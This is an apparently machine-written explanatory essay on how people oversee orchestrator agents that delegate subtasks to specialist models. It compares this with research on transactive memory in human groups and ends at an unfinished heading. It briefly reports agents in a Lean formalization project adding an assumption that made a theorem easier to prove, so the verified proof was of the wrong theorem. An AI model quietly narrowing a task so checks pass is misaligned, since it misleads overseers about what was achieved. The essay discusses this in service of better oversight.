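# Overseeing orchestrator agents that delegate work to specialist models

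## What is an orchestrator, and what is there to oversee?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or editing files, and uses the results to choose the next step. An orchestrator is an agent that mainly delegates. It divides a task, assigns the parts to other models or agents, and combines their results into one answer. A specialist is a model or agent that gets a part because it supposedly does that part better, faster or more cheaply than the alternatives. By late 2026 ordinary programming and office tools work this way. The overseer is the person or team that is responsible for the work and can correct or stop it. They often read only the combined answer.

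Suppose a manufacturer is about to license control software from a supplier in Brazil. The contract is forty pages of Portuguese, a language nobody at the firm reads. The head of purchasing uploads it and asks an orchestrator whether the terms are acceptable and what the licence will cost in its first year. The orchestrator has one specialist model translate the contract, another extract the important clauses, and a third calculate the tax that the firm must withhold when it pays a foreign licensor. Half an hour later, the head of purchasing receives a two-page memo.

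### One delegation, step by step

The orchestrator first has to split the request and put the parts in order. The order matters here because the clause extractor works from the translation and the tax calculation starts from the fee clause.

Then it picks a specialist for each part. In the toolkit that Anthropic sells for building such systems, every specialist carries a short written description, and the orchestrating model matches the task against those descriptions, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. (Agents from other companies can advertise their skills on machine-readable pages known as agent cards.) Price often enters the choice too. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, write the orchestrator's objective as maximising

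E[ 1{Success(G)} − λ · Cost(τ) ],

that is, one point if the task G succeeds, minus the cost of the whole run τ multiplied by a weight λ. With a high λ, a cheap specialist that fails somewhat more often is the correct choice by the system's own standard. The head of purchasing has probably never heard of λ.

Next come the instructions. The system that Ruan and colleagues built, AOrchestra, describes every subagent (an agent that another agent starts to carry out one subtask) by four fields: instruction, context, tools and model. The instruction states the objective and what counts as success. The context is the background the subagent works from, the tools fix what it is able to do, and the model is the network that does the work. For the supplier contract, the orchestrator might fill them in like this:

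| | Translation | Clause extraction | Tax calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Put the contract into English, keeping clause numbers | List every clause on price, liability and termination | Work out the tax to withhold on the first year's fee |
| Context | The Portuguese text | The English translation | The fee clause in English; the supplier's country |
| Tools | File reader | File reader, text search | Calculator, database of tax rates |
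| Model | One with a good record in Portuguese | A fast, cheap one | One that writes and runs code |

Ruan and colleagues group instruction and context as working memory, and tools and model as capabilities. An overseer can use the same grouping, since a subagent may fail because it lacks skill or because nobody told it something it needed to know.

AOrchestra's orchestrator can only delegate, which starts a subagent with the four fields filled in, or finish, which ends the run with a final answer. It never opens the contract itself. Each delegation typically returns a short summary of the result, any files or references the subagent produced, and error messages if the run failed. The orchestrator adds these to what it already has and chooses again. In the experiments, it could make ten attempts and each subagent could take fifty steps, so an answer based on ten summaries could depend on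 as many as five hundred subagent actions.

### What each side cannot see

A subagent normally runs in a separate context, which means its model works from its own text and cannot see the conversation that led to the task. In Anthropic's toolkit, it starts with its own standing instructions, the orchestrator's message, its tool definitions and usually a file of project notes. It does not get the results of the orchestrator's earlier tool calls. Suppose the head of purchasing mentioned at the start that the firm's Irish subsidiary will pay the fee. That may change the tax, but the tax specialist will not have that information unless the orchestrator includes it in the message. The head of purchasing cannot fully fix this by choosing the specialist herself. Naming a subagent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can guarantee that it runs, but Claude still writes the task prompt, according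 to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

The orchestrator's view is also limited, because it receives only the subagent's final message, which it may then summarise again for the user. If the translator considered two readings of *valor líquido* in the fee clause, net of tax and net of discounts, but its final message gives only one, the orchestrator has no reason to doubt the translation. Missing tools can also go unnoticed. Anthropic notes that when a developer omits a tool from a subagent's list, the model works without it and raises no error. A tax specialist without the database of rates may supply a rate from memory.

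Subagents' intermediate work is better kept out of the orchestrator's view. Exploration notes, test logs and the like bury the requirements and decisions that matter and make the session less reliable, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a background page on the company's programming tool Codex. Ruan and colleagues varied how much of the orchestrator's context went to the subagents, using 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research questions for AI assistants. They reported 86% correct when subagents got the instruction alone, 84% when they got everything, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what was relevant. The advantage of selection rests on a handful of questions, and the scores they give by difficulty level actually work out at 84%, 84% and 92%. Still, selecting relevant context improved on the instruction alone, while passing everything along did not, and the orchestrator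 has to make that selection before anyone has done the subtask.

A subagent that discovers a problem halfway through its task may have no way to report it. Chen (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, observes that existing methods fix a subagent's goal and equipment when they create it, and proposes letting it ask the orchestrator for changes at any point. Across three benchmarks, this raised task success by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest alternative. Commercial tools have moved some way in this direction. In Claude Code, the orchestrator can send a correction to a running subagent. It can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation but, like other subagents, sends back only its result.

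Subagents can also delegate. The clause extractor might start one helper for each annex, and a helper might start another to check a cross-reference. A delegation chain is a series of agents in which each passes part of its task to the next. Anthropic's toolkit allows three layers below the main agent by default, with up to twenty subagents running at once. With three layers, a finding from the bottom passes through four messages before it reaches the head of purchasing, and only the agent that wrote the first message has read the page the finding came from.

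A trace is the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and intermediate results. Claude Code keeps each subagent's trace in a separate file. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that when an agent compresses its own history to save space, mistakes are silent, later reasoning builds on them, and nobody can recover the original. Separate traces make a bad summary less dangerous because an overseer can still check the full record, though she needs a reason to look and the time to read several hundred steps.

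### Routers, expert layers and orchestrators in name only

A router also chooses among models, but it only sends one query to one model and returns the reply. In AOrchestra's terms, it fills in the model field and leaves the instruction as the user wrote it. An overseer who doubts a router's answer can put the same question to another model and compare the answers. An orchestrator writes the questions it sends to other models, so the overseer may have no single question to repeat.

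Many large language models also contain "experts" of a different kind. In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers consist of many parallel blocks, and a small gating function sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of them. The blocks are trained together and need not divide the work by subjects a person would recognise. They don't receive written instructions or write reports. The "translation expert" in the supplier example, by contrast, is a whole model with its own trace, and someone could in principle test it on Portuguese contracts before relying on it.

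Zhu and colleagues describe "pseudo-orchestration", in which the agent in charge does most of the reasoning itself and never produces a division of the task that anyone could check. They propose having the model write out a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, which a deterministic program then executes. For the contract, such a graph would show that the tax figure depends on the translation. Without one, the head of purchasing may not know whether a tax specialist took part.

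### Systems in use in late 2026

Programming tools adopted the pattern early. By March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison could list subagent documentation for several coding products, and *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as mainstream systems that work this way. According to OpenAI's set-up guide, *Subagents*, Codex starts specialised agents in parallel and collects their results in one response, and developers can give each agent a different model. For jobs that need dozens or hundreds of agents, Anthropic moves the orchestration out of the conversation and into a script.

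Groth (2026), who makes Mac apps, describes in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* how he used to carry information between his agents by hand, pasting a bug report from the customer-support thread into a coding thread and trying to remember which agent was changing which part of the code. In late August he began giving each project one orchestrator, which creates the other agents, does no building itself and is his main point of contact. Within two weeks his agents had made more commits (saved changes to the code) to one of his apps than he had in five years, and he now describes himself as the bottleneck. This is one developer's report about his own products, and the number of commits is weak evidence of their quality, but it shows how quickly agents can produce more work than the person responsible for it can keep up with.

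Perplexity Computer combines models from different makers. When the search company Perplexity launched it in February 2026, it used 19 models, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the orchestrator, Fortune (2026) reported. The specialists included Google's Gemini for deep research, Grok for quick tasks, and ChatGPT 5.2 for recall over long texts, according to Techzine. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes the September version, in which a model in the cloud splits the task and passes any part that involves private files to a subagent on the user's Mac. The subagent runs a small model from Google or Alibaba, or a version of the Alibaba model that Perplexity trained further. In October, Perplexity added a mode that keeps the whole agent on the Mac (Voorhees, *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents*, 2026).

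In one of Perplexity's demonstrations, a lawyer uses privileged case files on her Mac to update a draft brief while a cloud agent gathers public case law. This arrangement protects the client, but it means the local model gets the confidential work because of where it runs, even if another model would be better at reading case files. And unless the user agrees to share those files, the cloud orchestrator cannot check the local model's reading against them.

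### The overseer's three questions

**Did each part go to an agent able to do it?** The memo that the head of purchasing receives may not name the specialists, let alone give their records on Brazilian contracts. The orchestrator chose them using its estimate of what each can do, and that estimate may be wrong. Groups of people face the same problem. Psychologists study it as transactive memory, which is the knowledge divided among a group's members together with their beliefs about who knows what. Sometimes it is best not to delegate at all. Ding and colleagues judged a single agent efficient enough for 77 of their 166 workplace tasks.

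**Is the combined result right?** Suppose the licence fee is €100,000 and the withholding rate is 15%. If the fee includes tax, the firm pays the supplier €85,000 and the tax office €15,000. If *valor líquido* entitles the supplier to €100,000 after tax, the firm owes 100,000 / 0.85, or about €117,647 in all. The tax specialist can calculate correctly and still get the wrong total if it works from the wrong clause. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue that a system made up of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Similarly, competent subagents don't seem to guarantee a competent system. When Ruan and colleagues kept the subagents' model fixed and swapped the orchestrator for a much smaller one, accuracy on GAIA fell from 80% to 57%.

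No software can check a contract memo the way it can check a formal proof, and even a perfect checker may not show whether agents did the task they were given. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had an orchestrator and its specialists write out a theorem of quantum physics in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Early on, the agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class of cases. Lean correctly accepted the proof, because the narrower theorem was true. Only when human reviewers read a plain-language blueprint of the project did they notice that it was the wrong theorem. By then many later results depended on it, and the agents had to reorganise them.

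**Who is responsible if the memo is wrong?** If the firm signs and then owes €17,647 more than the memo led it to expect, it could blame the head of purchasing, the company that sells the orchestrator, the makers of three models, or whoever wrote the description that got the tax specialist chosen. Finding out which of them made the mistake would require the traces, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default.

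## How do human groups track who knows what?

Without an orchestrator, the head of purchasing would have to take the Brazilian contract to colleagues. She might remember that Marta in accounts dealt with the tax on a German licence two years ago, and that Owen, the company lawyer, knows a good translator. She can get the contract read without knowing Portuguese or the rules on withholding tax, as long as she knows whom to ask.

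The psychologist Daniel Wegner began studying arrangements of this kind in the 1980s. In 1985, he, Giuliano and Hertel described how couples divide up what they have to remember. In *Transactive Memory* (1987), Wegner presented the idea as a contemporary version of the "group mind", an old notion that a group can have mental properties that none of its members has. His version involves nothing mysterious, since two partners can together remember more than either could alone if each remembers different things and knows roughly what the other remembers.

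*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) points out that computers with separate memories can share what they hold if each one keeps a directory, a short record of what the others store. People have no common memory bank either, so they need something similar. A person's directory is her set of beliefs about who knows or can do what, such as "Marta knows about foreign tax." Keeping an entry takes much less effort than learning the subject it points to, but someone who hasn't learned the subject often can't check whether the entry is right. The head of purchasing, for example, would have less need of Marta if she could tell good tax advice from bad herself.

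A transactive memory system is a group's divided knowledge, together with the members' directories of who knows what and their ways of using both. Many researchers define it more briefly as "a shared understanding of who knows what". Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, think this leaves out too much, because members also have to know different things and need working habits for storing and finding what they know. If Marta, Owen and the head of purchasing all knew the same contract law and nothing else, they would understand perfectly who knows what but gain almost nothing from it.

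### Three processes

In a 1995 article that took the computer comparison further, Wegner named three processes that such a system depends on: directory updating, information allocation and retrieval coordination. (The 1985 chapter had borrowed the terms encoding, storage and retrieval from research on individual memory.)

Directory updating means learning who knows what. People start with stereotypes based on a stranger's age or sex, then replace them with better evidence. They negotiate some entries in the directory, as when one partner agrees to do the bills and becomes the household's expert on money. They infer others from what people reveal about themselves, so someone who loves the zoo probably knows something about animals. They also notice who had access to the information. Whoever took the call about Saturday's party, or talked to the host longest or most recently, presumably knows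 most about it. Wegner and colleagues describe all of these as reasonable grounds for an entry, but none of them tests what a person knows. Marta, for example, got her entry by handling a German licence, and the rules for a Brazilian one may be quite different.

Information allocation means sending new information to the member responsible for the subject. If the supplier emails the head of purchasing that its registered office has moved, she forwards the message to Marta, because the move may affect the tax. The head of purchasing then doesn't need to remember it herself.

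Retrieval coordination means planning how to find information based on who knows what. She asks Marta about the tax. Her directory doesn't list a translator, so she asks Owen, who has his own directory. If an answer turns out to be wrong, she can correct her directory.

Lewis and Herndon stress that the directory and the processes change each other as the group works. Because everyone sends tax questions to Marta, she learns more about tax and her colleagues stop trying to. The directory entry for Marta becomes more accurate partly because people act on it. Members can also discover links between what they separately know, which researchers call integrations. Owen may know that *valor líquido* in this contract means net of tax, and Marta may know how to gross up a net fee. They have to talk before either of them learns that a €100,000 licence will cost about €117,647.

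To divide what they remember, partners seem to need both a belief about what the other knows and a reason to rely on that belief. Hollingshead (2001), in *Cognitive Interdependence and Convergent Expectations in Transactive Memory*, led participants to expect a partner whose knowledge was either similar to their own or different. She also used four incentive schemes that varied how much participants' rewards depended on recalling the same information as their partner or different information. Memories differed most when partners had different expertise and earned more by remembering different things, and overlapped most when partners had similar expertise and earned more by remembering the same things.

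### Couples, strangers and 64 sentences

Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 couples on a Texas campus who had been dating exclusively for at least three months. Some people worked with their partner, and others worked with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. To set who would remember what, the experimenters told some pairs of each kind which member was "the expert" in each of seven subjects (science, food, spelling, alcohol, history, television and psychology). They left the other pairs to manage as they liked. They copied each assignment from the way an earlier participant had divided the same subjects.

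Each pair then had eight minutes to study 64 sentences, each with an underlined item to remember, such as "Midori is a Japanese melon liqueur". The partners expected a joint test and were not allowed to talk. After each pair had spent five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the experimenters separated the partners and asked each to write down every item they could remember. A pair scored a point for any item that at least one of them recalled.

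| | Couples, no subjects assigned | Couples, subjects assigned | Strangers, no subjects assigned | Strangers, subjects assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall per pair | 31.40 | 23.75 | 27.64 | 30.14 |
| Average recall per person | 18.90 | 13.66 | 16.31 | 18.21 |

Couples remembered nearly four more items than strangers when no subjects were assigned, but over six fewer when they were. Strangers remembered slightly more with assigned subjects, but the difference was not statistically significant. These comparisons use the averages in the paper's table. Text later on the same page gives different averages for the strangers, 25.43 and 30.78, but the table's averages fit the individual scores better, and the pattern is the same with either set.

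Wegner and colleagues infer that the couples already had an unspoken division of labour, and that the imposed one interfered with it. On average, couples agreed about which partner was more expert in 5.52 of the seven subjects, compared with 4.04 for strangers and 3.5 by chance. The assignment had no effect on the jigsaw puzzle, so it doesn't seem to have simply annoyed or distracted them.

The experiment is less conclusive than its fame suggests. The couples' advantage when no subjects were assigned only just reached significance on a one-tailed test, and the authors call it "not particularly robust". More importantly, partners studied in silence, wrote their answers apart and never asked each other for anything. The results therefore concern how people take in information when they expect to share the work. They can't show whether one partner can retrieve a fact through the other.

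There is also little sign that couples split the list more cleanly than strangers did. If they had, fewer items should have appeared on both partners' lists. Instead, the number of items that both recalled and the number that only one recalled followed the same pattern as the total. The effect came mostly from how much each individual remembered. When the researchers looked for the cause, they found that people working with their own partner did especially badly on subjects they considered their own and had also been assigned by the experimenter. They recalled 17% of those items, against 28% for people working with strangers. One possible explanation is that naming a role disrupts it, as a tennis stroke can falter when the player starts to analyse it. But only 21 couples supplied complete data for this comparison, and nobody had predicted the result. The review *Transactive memory in small,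 intimate groups* (2018) treats the general problem as still open. Researchers have to choose between studying the person and studying the group, and find a way to measure whether a group's memory is more than the sum of its members' memories.

### Learning to build a radio together

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) extended the research from couples to work groups. They taught people to assemble a radio, some individually and others with the group they would later work in. When the groups later built the radio, those that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer errors. Everyone had received the same training, so the difference presumably came from something people learn by training together.

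Liang and colleagues had raters watch videotapes of the groups assembling the radio. The raters looked for members specialising in different parts of the assembly, coordinating smoothly, and trusting one another's knowledge of the radio. Groups that had trained together showed more of all three, and the researchers credited their better performance to transactive memory.

Groups that trained together on the radio task seem to have performed better because their members knew who was good at which part of the job. People who train together also get to know one another, and perhaps like one another more, but that familiarity didn't seem to be enough. In a 1996 follow-up, Moreland, Argote and Krishnan gave a team-building exercise to groups whose members had trained apart, and those groups still did not perform as well as the ones that had trained together.

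If so, it should be possible to supply that knowledge directly. Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) trained people apart and then, before the group began work, gave them written feedback that ranked the members' skills at the various parts of the task. Although the members had not talked to one another about the radio beforehand, the feedback strengthened the groups' transactive memory and improved their performance. A group can therefore get a useful directory of who knows what from written information, without first working together.

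However, the rankings came from the experimenters, who had no reason to flatter anyone. The experiment didn't test what would happen if each member had written their own entry, or if the rankings had been wrong.

How much transactive memory helps also depends on the task. Building a radio has separable steps, everyone wants the same outcome, and nobody can dispute whether the radio works. Lewis and Herndon predict that transactive memory should be most useful under these conditions. They expect it to help most with carrying out a job and somewhat less with generating ideas or choosing between options. They also expect it to help less when nobody can demonstrate the right answer, because members with different expertise may disagree more. These are proposals for research, but they fit the earlier results, in which Lewis and Herndon see a strong link between transactive memory and performance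 for production and assembly tasks and a fairly weak one for some others. Checking a supplier's contract falls somewhere in between. The parts are separable and everyone wants a correct memo, but nobody can demonstrate that the terms are "acceptable" the way they can demonstrate that a radio works.

A computer simulation in *The Contingent Effects of Transactive Memory* suggests why a directory of who knows what should help. Simulated groups with a transactive memory responded faster because they found knowledge more easily, and made better decisions because they could use what they knew about one another to coordinate the task.

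### What makes a directory good

Suppose the head of purchasing believes that Marta can calculate the tax. Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, would break this belief into a task (working out the first-year cost), an expertise (foreign withholding tax) and a person (Marta), which together form a "task-expertise-person unit". The links between them can fail separately. Marta may know less about withholding tax than people think. Or she may know it very well, but the real difficulty may be the wording of the fee clause, which calls for a different expertise. The work then goes to the wrong person even though the belief about Marta is true.

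Groups build these units, evaluate them and use them. Brandon and Hollingshead argue that transactive memory develops in a partly linear and partly cyclical way, whereas earlier research tended to treat its development as linear. They propose three ways to describe the quality of the resulting system. Accuracy is the degree to which members' beliefs about one another's expertise are true. Sharedness is the degree to which members have the same picture of the system. Validation is the degree to which members take part in it. For example, Marta accepts that tax questions are hers, and her colleagues send them to her. They use "convergence" for the best state, in which all three are high.

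Sharedness, validation and accuracy can vary separately. If the whole firm, including Marta, wrongly believes that she understands Brazilian tax, then sharedness and validation are perfect for that entry and accuracy is zero. To the people in the firm, this would feel much like a good system, because questions would go quickly to the agreed person and answers would come back promptly. If instead Marta does understand Brazilian tax but only Owen has noticed, his directory is accurate on that entry, but the head of purchasing will probably pay an outside adviser. The couples in Texas showed high sharedness, since partners agreed about who was the expert in most subjects. Their agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because Wegner and colleagues compared the partners' judgements with each other and not with a test of what each partner knew.

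Sharedness also leaves open how many people need a good directory. In *The Catalyst Effect*, Mell, van Knippenberg and van Ginkel observe that research on transactive memory tends to assume that knowledge of who knows what is spread evenly through a team. They contrast this decentralised structure with a centralised one, in which a single member holds most of that knowledge. Many offices have someone like this, whom everyone asks when they don't know who can help. This spares everyone else the effort of keeping a directory, but a mistake in that person's directory can affect any request that goes through them.

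### Measuring it outside the laboratory

Experimenters can give a group a list to remember and see who recalls what. This is much harder with a consulting team or a hospital ward, so field researchers usually rely on questionnaires. The standard one, which Kyle Lewis published in 2003, has 15 statements that team members rate on a five-point scale. It builds on the three signs that Liang and colleagues looked for on their videotapes: specialisation (members have different knowledge), credibility (they rely on one another's knowledge) and coordination (they work together smoothly).

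Lewis and Herndon warn that these three scores are only signs of a transactive memory system and not its parts. Doctors make a similar distinction between a fever and an infection. In simplified form, the statistical model behind the scale is

specialisation = a₁T + e₁
credibility = a₂T + e₂
coordination = a₃T + e₃

where T is the strength of the transactive memory system, which nobody observes directly. Each a gives how strongly a sign responds to T, and each e stands for everything else that affects that sign. The model assumes that the e's are unrelated to one another. Then, if teams that score high on one sign also score high on the others, T must be the reason.

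So a single score means little on its own. A team with a strict timetable or a firm boss, for example, may coordinate very well with no transactive memory. Only high scores on all three count as evidence of one, and even then the conclusion depends on the assumption about the e's. Suppose a team has just won a big contract. Its members may feel generous and rate one another as more specialised, more credible and better coordinated than they did a week earlier. All three scores would go up, so the model's estimate of transactive memory would rise too.

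The scale is at least consistent. A guide from UC San Diego gives its reliability coefficients (Cronbach's alpha) as above 0.80 for both individual members and whole teams, which means that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with other statements in the same group. The coefficients don't measure whether those answers are accurate.

### How strong is the link with performance?

In their meta-analysis *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler and colleagues (2021) found correlations of about 0.35 between team cognition and team performance under several of the conditions they compared. Team cognition includes both transactive memory and "team mental models", the knowledge about the work that members have in common, so the figure is only a rough guide to transactive memory alone.

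A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in performance (0.35² ≈ 0.12). If both quantities follow a bell curve, then of two teams picked at random, the one with better cognition would perform better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a respectable result for research on teams, but it is far from a guarantee that a group with a good directory will do good work.

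*Transactive memory systems in context* (Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) drew on 76 studies and found that transactive memory was more strongly associated with performance in countries where people more readily accept unequal power and feel more loyalty to their own group. Transactive memory tended to be stronger in teams with effective leaders, more skilled members or volatile environments. It tended to be weaker in teams whose members had more varied information, even though these teams have the most to gain from knowing who knows what. Perhaps their members also find it hardest to judge one another's knowledge.

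Most of this evidence has an important weakness for anyone borrowing the idea, because it comes from questionnaires that record members' impressions. A credibility score measures how much members trust their colleagues' knowledge, and it will be just as high if that trust is misplaced. Marta's colleagues could give her top marks on every relevant statement while she applies the German rules to the Brazilian licence. Performance may also affect the answers. Members of a successful team have good reason to conclude that their colleagues are experts, in which case the correlation would partly reflect the effect of success on the scores.

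One reply comes from another meta-analysis, Zhou and Pazos's *Empirical perspectives of transactive memory systems* (2020), which found that the way researchers measured transactive memory did not change its association with team outcomes. If the association reflected only impressions, one might expect questionnaires to produce a stronger link than other methods do. This is somewhat reassuring, although different methods can give the same correlation for different reasons.

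A more direct method is to test whether members' beliefs about who knows what are accurate. Austin (2003) scored established work groups on how much their members knew, how specialised they were, how far they agreed about who knew what, and whether those beliefs were accurate. Groups with higher combined scores met their goals more fully and received better evaluations, including from people outside the group. Such studies take more work than giving members a questionnaire of 15 statements. To check the belief that Marta knows about foreign tax, for example, a researcher needs a test of foreign tax and somebody competent to mark it.

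## How does that tracking fail in human groups?

Most firms will never test Marta on foreign tax, so the head of purchasing will keep sending her tax questions until an answer turns out badly wrong. Some mistakes in a directory last for years because they cause no trouble in ordinary work. Research on human groups has found five main ways a directory can fail, some of which are much easier than others for someone inside the group to spot.

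### Judging competence by the wrong signs

Misattributed competence is a directory entry that overstates, understates or misidentifies someone's ability. Such errors are hard to avoid because people can't see expertise directly and have to infer it from visible cues, many of which have little to do with the task.

One such sign is a person's sex. Lewis and Herndon report that participants in Hollingshead and Fraidin's 2003 study of pairs used gender stereotypes to guess what their partner knew, and that these guesses affected who took responsibility for which subjects. In *Transactive memory and gender stereotypes*, Craig found signs of the same thing in pairs and groups doing word-recall and general-knowledge tasks, and warns that such groups may leave some of their expertise unused.

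A stereotype can also become true because people act on it. *I Know What I'm Doing* (Fraidin and Hollingshead, 2005) describes a cycle in which stereotypes influence who gets a task, the task gives that person experience, and the experience confirms the stereotype. If Marta's colleagues first gave her the tax work because they assumed a woman would be careful with forms, a test might now confirm she is the best person to ask, but partly because nobody else got the practice.

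Status can mislead people in a similar way. Bunderson (2003), in *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, studied self-managed production teams at a large American technology firm. He compared task-related signs, such as experience and education, with broad social categories, such as gender and ethnicity. Teams that had been together longer and shared decisions relied more on the task-related signs, while newer, more centralised teams relied more on social categories. Teams performed better when their most influential members had the relevant background. This is a correlation, and a long career is only a rough sign of skill, though a better one than age or sex.

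Social categories affected members' influence only by changing who seemed expert, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues* (2004). This makes the mistake hard for group members to notice, because a member who defers to the oldest man in the room probably believes she is deferring to the person who knows most.

People also judge expertise by how much someone talks. Bottger (1981), in *Group composition and performance*, used the NASA moon exercise, in which people imagine they have crash-landed on the moon and rank pieces of equipment by how much each would help them survive. Researchers then compare their ranking with NASA's. Bottger found that the influence members seemed to have depended mainly on how much they took part, while their actual influence depended mainly on their expertise. So these groups were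 better at using their experts than at identifying them. If asked afterwards whom to consult next time, they might well have named the most talkative members. Littlepage and colleagues reported in 1995 that talkative members also seemed more expert to the rest of their group.

Confidence may be no better as a guide. Phillips and Thomas-Hunt put either a male or a female expert in each group and found that the groups with a female expert performed worse, according to Kellogg Insight's *When What You Know Is Not Enough*. Male experts were no more confident of their influence on the group than male non-experts, so the men's confidence did not indicate who had the expertise.

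A member can at least ask what an entry is based on. If the head of purchasing asks herself why she trusts Marta on Brazilian tax, she will remember a German licence and perhaps a firm tone of voice. That should make her less sure of the entry, but only a test can show whether Marta's answers are right. The test should also include the colleagues nobody thinks to ask, so that it can find overlooked experts.

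### When the members change

Suppose Marta retires and Jonas takes over her desk. People will probably bring him the tax questions they used to bring her, although they know only where he sits.

Lewis, Belliveau, Herndon and Keller (2007) tested what happens when a group's membership changes. Groups learned an assembly task together, and the researchers then kept some groups intact, replaced one member in others, and mixed the rest so that all the members were new to one another. The groups with one replacement did worse than both the intact groups and the fully mixed ones, so an outdated idea of who knew what was apparently worse than none.

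The remaining members tended to ignore what the newcomer could contribute and expected them to fill the old member's role. Lewis and Herndon attribute the damage to how the groups used their knowledge, not to gaps in it. When the researchers coached groups to pause and reflect on what their members knew, the harm disappeared, and these groups outperformed the ones that had kept all their members.

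Whether replacing a member harms a group may also depend on who can talk to whom. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) reports an experiment in which 109 groups of four built a small program that collected and sorted news items. Each member had special information about one part of the program and could communicate only by instant message. In some groups everyone could message everyone else, while in others all messages had to go through one central member, as they do through an orchestrator. After a practice session, the researchers replaced a randomly chosen member in some groups with a newcomer who was given the same training and special information. The groups then wrote the program and suggested new features for it.

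| | Everyone could message everyone | All messages went through one member |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a replacement on errors | +0.72 | −1.59 |
| Effect of a replacement on useful new features | −1.28 | +1.36 |
| Transactive memory score, same members | 55.1 | 50.9 |
| Transactive memory score, one replaced | 52.4 | 52.9 |

These effects are fairly large, since the average group made about two errors, but they are uncertain. The difference between the two layouts was statistically significant on each measure, but none of the changes in the groups with open messaging was significant by itself. The central layout helped groups absorb a newcomer, perhaps because everyone could immediately see how the group worked and nobody could bypass the new person. Members of these groups sent a much larger share of their messages to the newcomer. But the layout weakened transactive memory in groups that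 kept the same members, who had fewer chances to learn about one another.

Other studies cast doubt on whether changing a group's members is generally harmful. Kush (2016), in *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems*, had 68 groups of three build an electrical circuit. He trained some groups together and others apart, then replaced a member in some groups of each kind. He found no direct effect of the replacement on transactive memory or performance. Groups with a strong transactive memory suffered less from the replacement than groups with a weak one, contrary to his prediction. Groups with a weak one coped better if their members also changed which parts of the job they did. Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 small groups over time and found that those with a temporary guest or occasional absences performed better.

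Groups may do worse because they carry on as before when a member is replaced, which would explain most of these results. Coaching groups to reflect, changing roles and routing messages through one person all make it harder to treat the newcomer like the person who left. Kush's strong groups fit this explanation less well, since they should have had the most settled habits to unlearn. Perhaps they also understood better what they had lost. Reorganising can also do harm. The couples in Texas, for example, remembered less when somebody else assigned their subjects.

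Telling people that a newcomer is good may not be enough either. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, describes an experiment in which a newcomer joined an existing pair, and a stated high ranking did not cancel the disadvantage of being new. The researchers suggest that groups usually work out a member's standing over time, so an explicit percentile may have little influence. Written rankings did help the radio builders whom Moreland and Myaskovsky trained separately, but everyone in those groups started at the same time.

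A directory can go out of date even if nobody leaves. Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, argues that people stop maintaining it as their workload grows, and considers this the main reason transactive memory has not spread beyond small, stable teams. The explanation sounds plausible to anyone who has used an office skills database, but he offers no measurements of his own.

Marta's colleagues know that she has retired, but it's much harder for them to see which of their habits depended on her. An outsider could give Jonas the last ten questions that people sent to Marta and mark his answers, and could also count how often anyone asks Jonas for something that Marta didn't know. If that never happens, his colleagues probably know what his position covers but haven't learned what he himself knows.

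### Everyone thinks someone else has it

Suppose an email about a change in Brazilian withholding tax goes to purchasing, accounts and the company lawyer. The head of purchasing assumes accounts will deal with it, accounts leaves it to the lawyer because it concerns the law, and the lawyer leaves it to accounts because it concerns tax. A transactive memory system is supposed to let people forget what someone else will remember, but here each of them relies on another to remember the change, and nobody does.

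Researchers have mostly studied these failures indirectly. In Hollingshead's 2001 experiment, for example, what people learned depended partly on what they expected their partner to know. If each partner had wrongly expected the other to cover a subject, presumably neither would have learned much of it.

The classic evidence that people leave things to one another comes from emergencies. In 1968, Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices was a recording of someone who seemed to have a seizure. Of the participants who thought only they could hear it, 85% reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

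The real participant was always alone, but it's possible to calculate what a group of people behaving this way would achieve. If five listeners each had a 31% chance of getting help, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If two listeners each have an independent 62% chance of responding, the chance that at least one responds is about 86%. So adding listeners would have made the victim no safer. Remembering a tax rule is very different from responding to a seizure, and colleagues, unlike strangers on an intercom, can agree on responsibilities in advance. Still, the calculation shows why copying more people into an email may not make it more likely that somebody will deal with it.

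Gaps can also appear when people leave. Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, points out that teams often lose a member without getting a replacement. Everyone may then assume somebody else took over that member's subjects.

Members of a group can hardly see this kind of failure until somebody needs the missing knowledge. Each member knows she lacks it, but she expects to, since it isn't her job. An outsider can easily find the gap by asking each person separately who handles Brazilian tax, and then putting a real question to whoever they name. If accounts names the lawyer and the lawyer names accounts, the gap is clear before either is tested.

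### Talking about what everybody already knows

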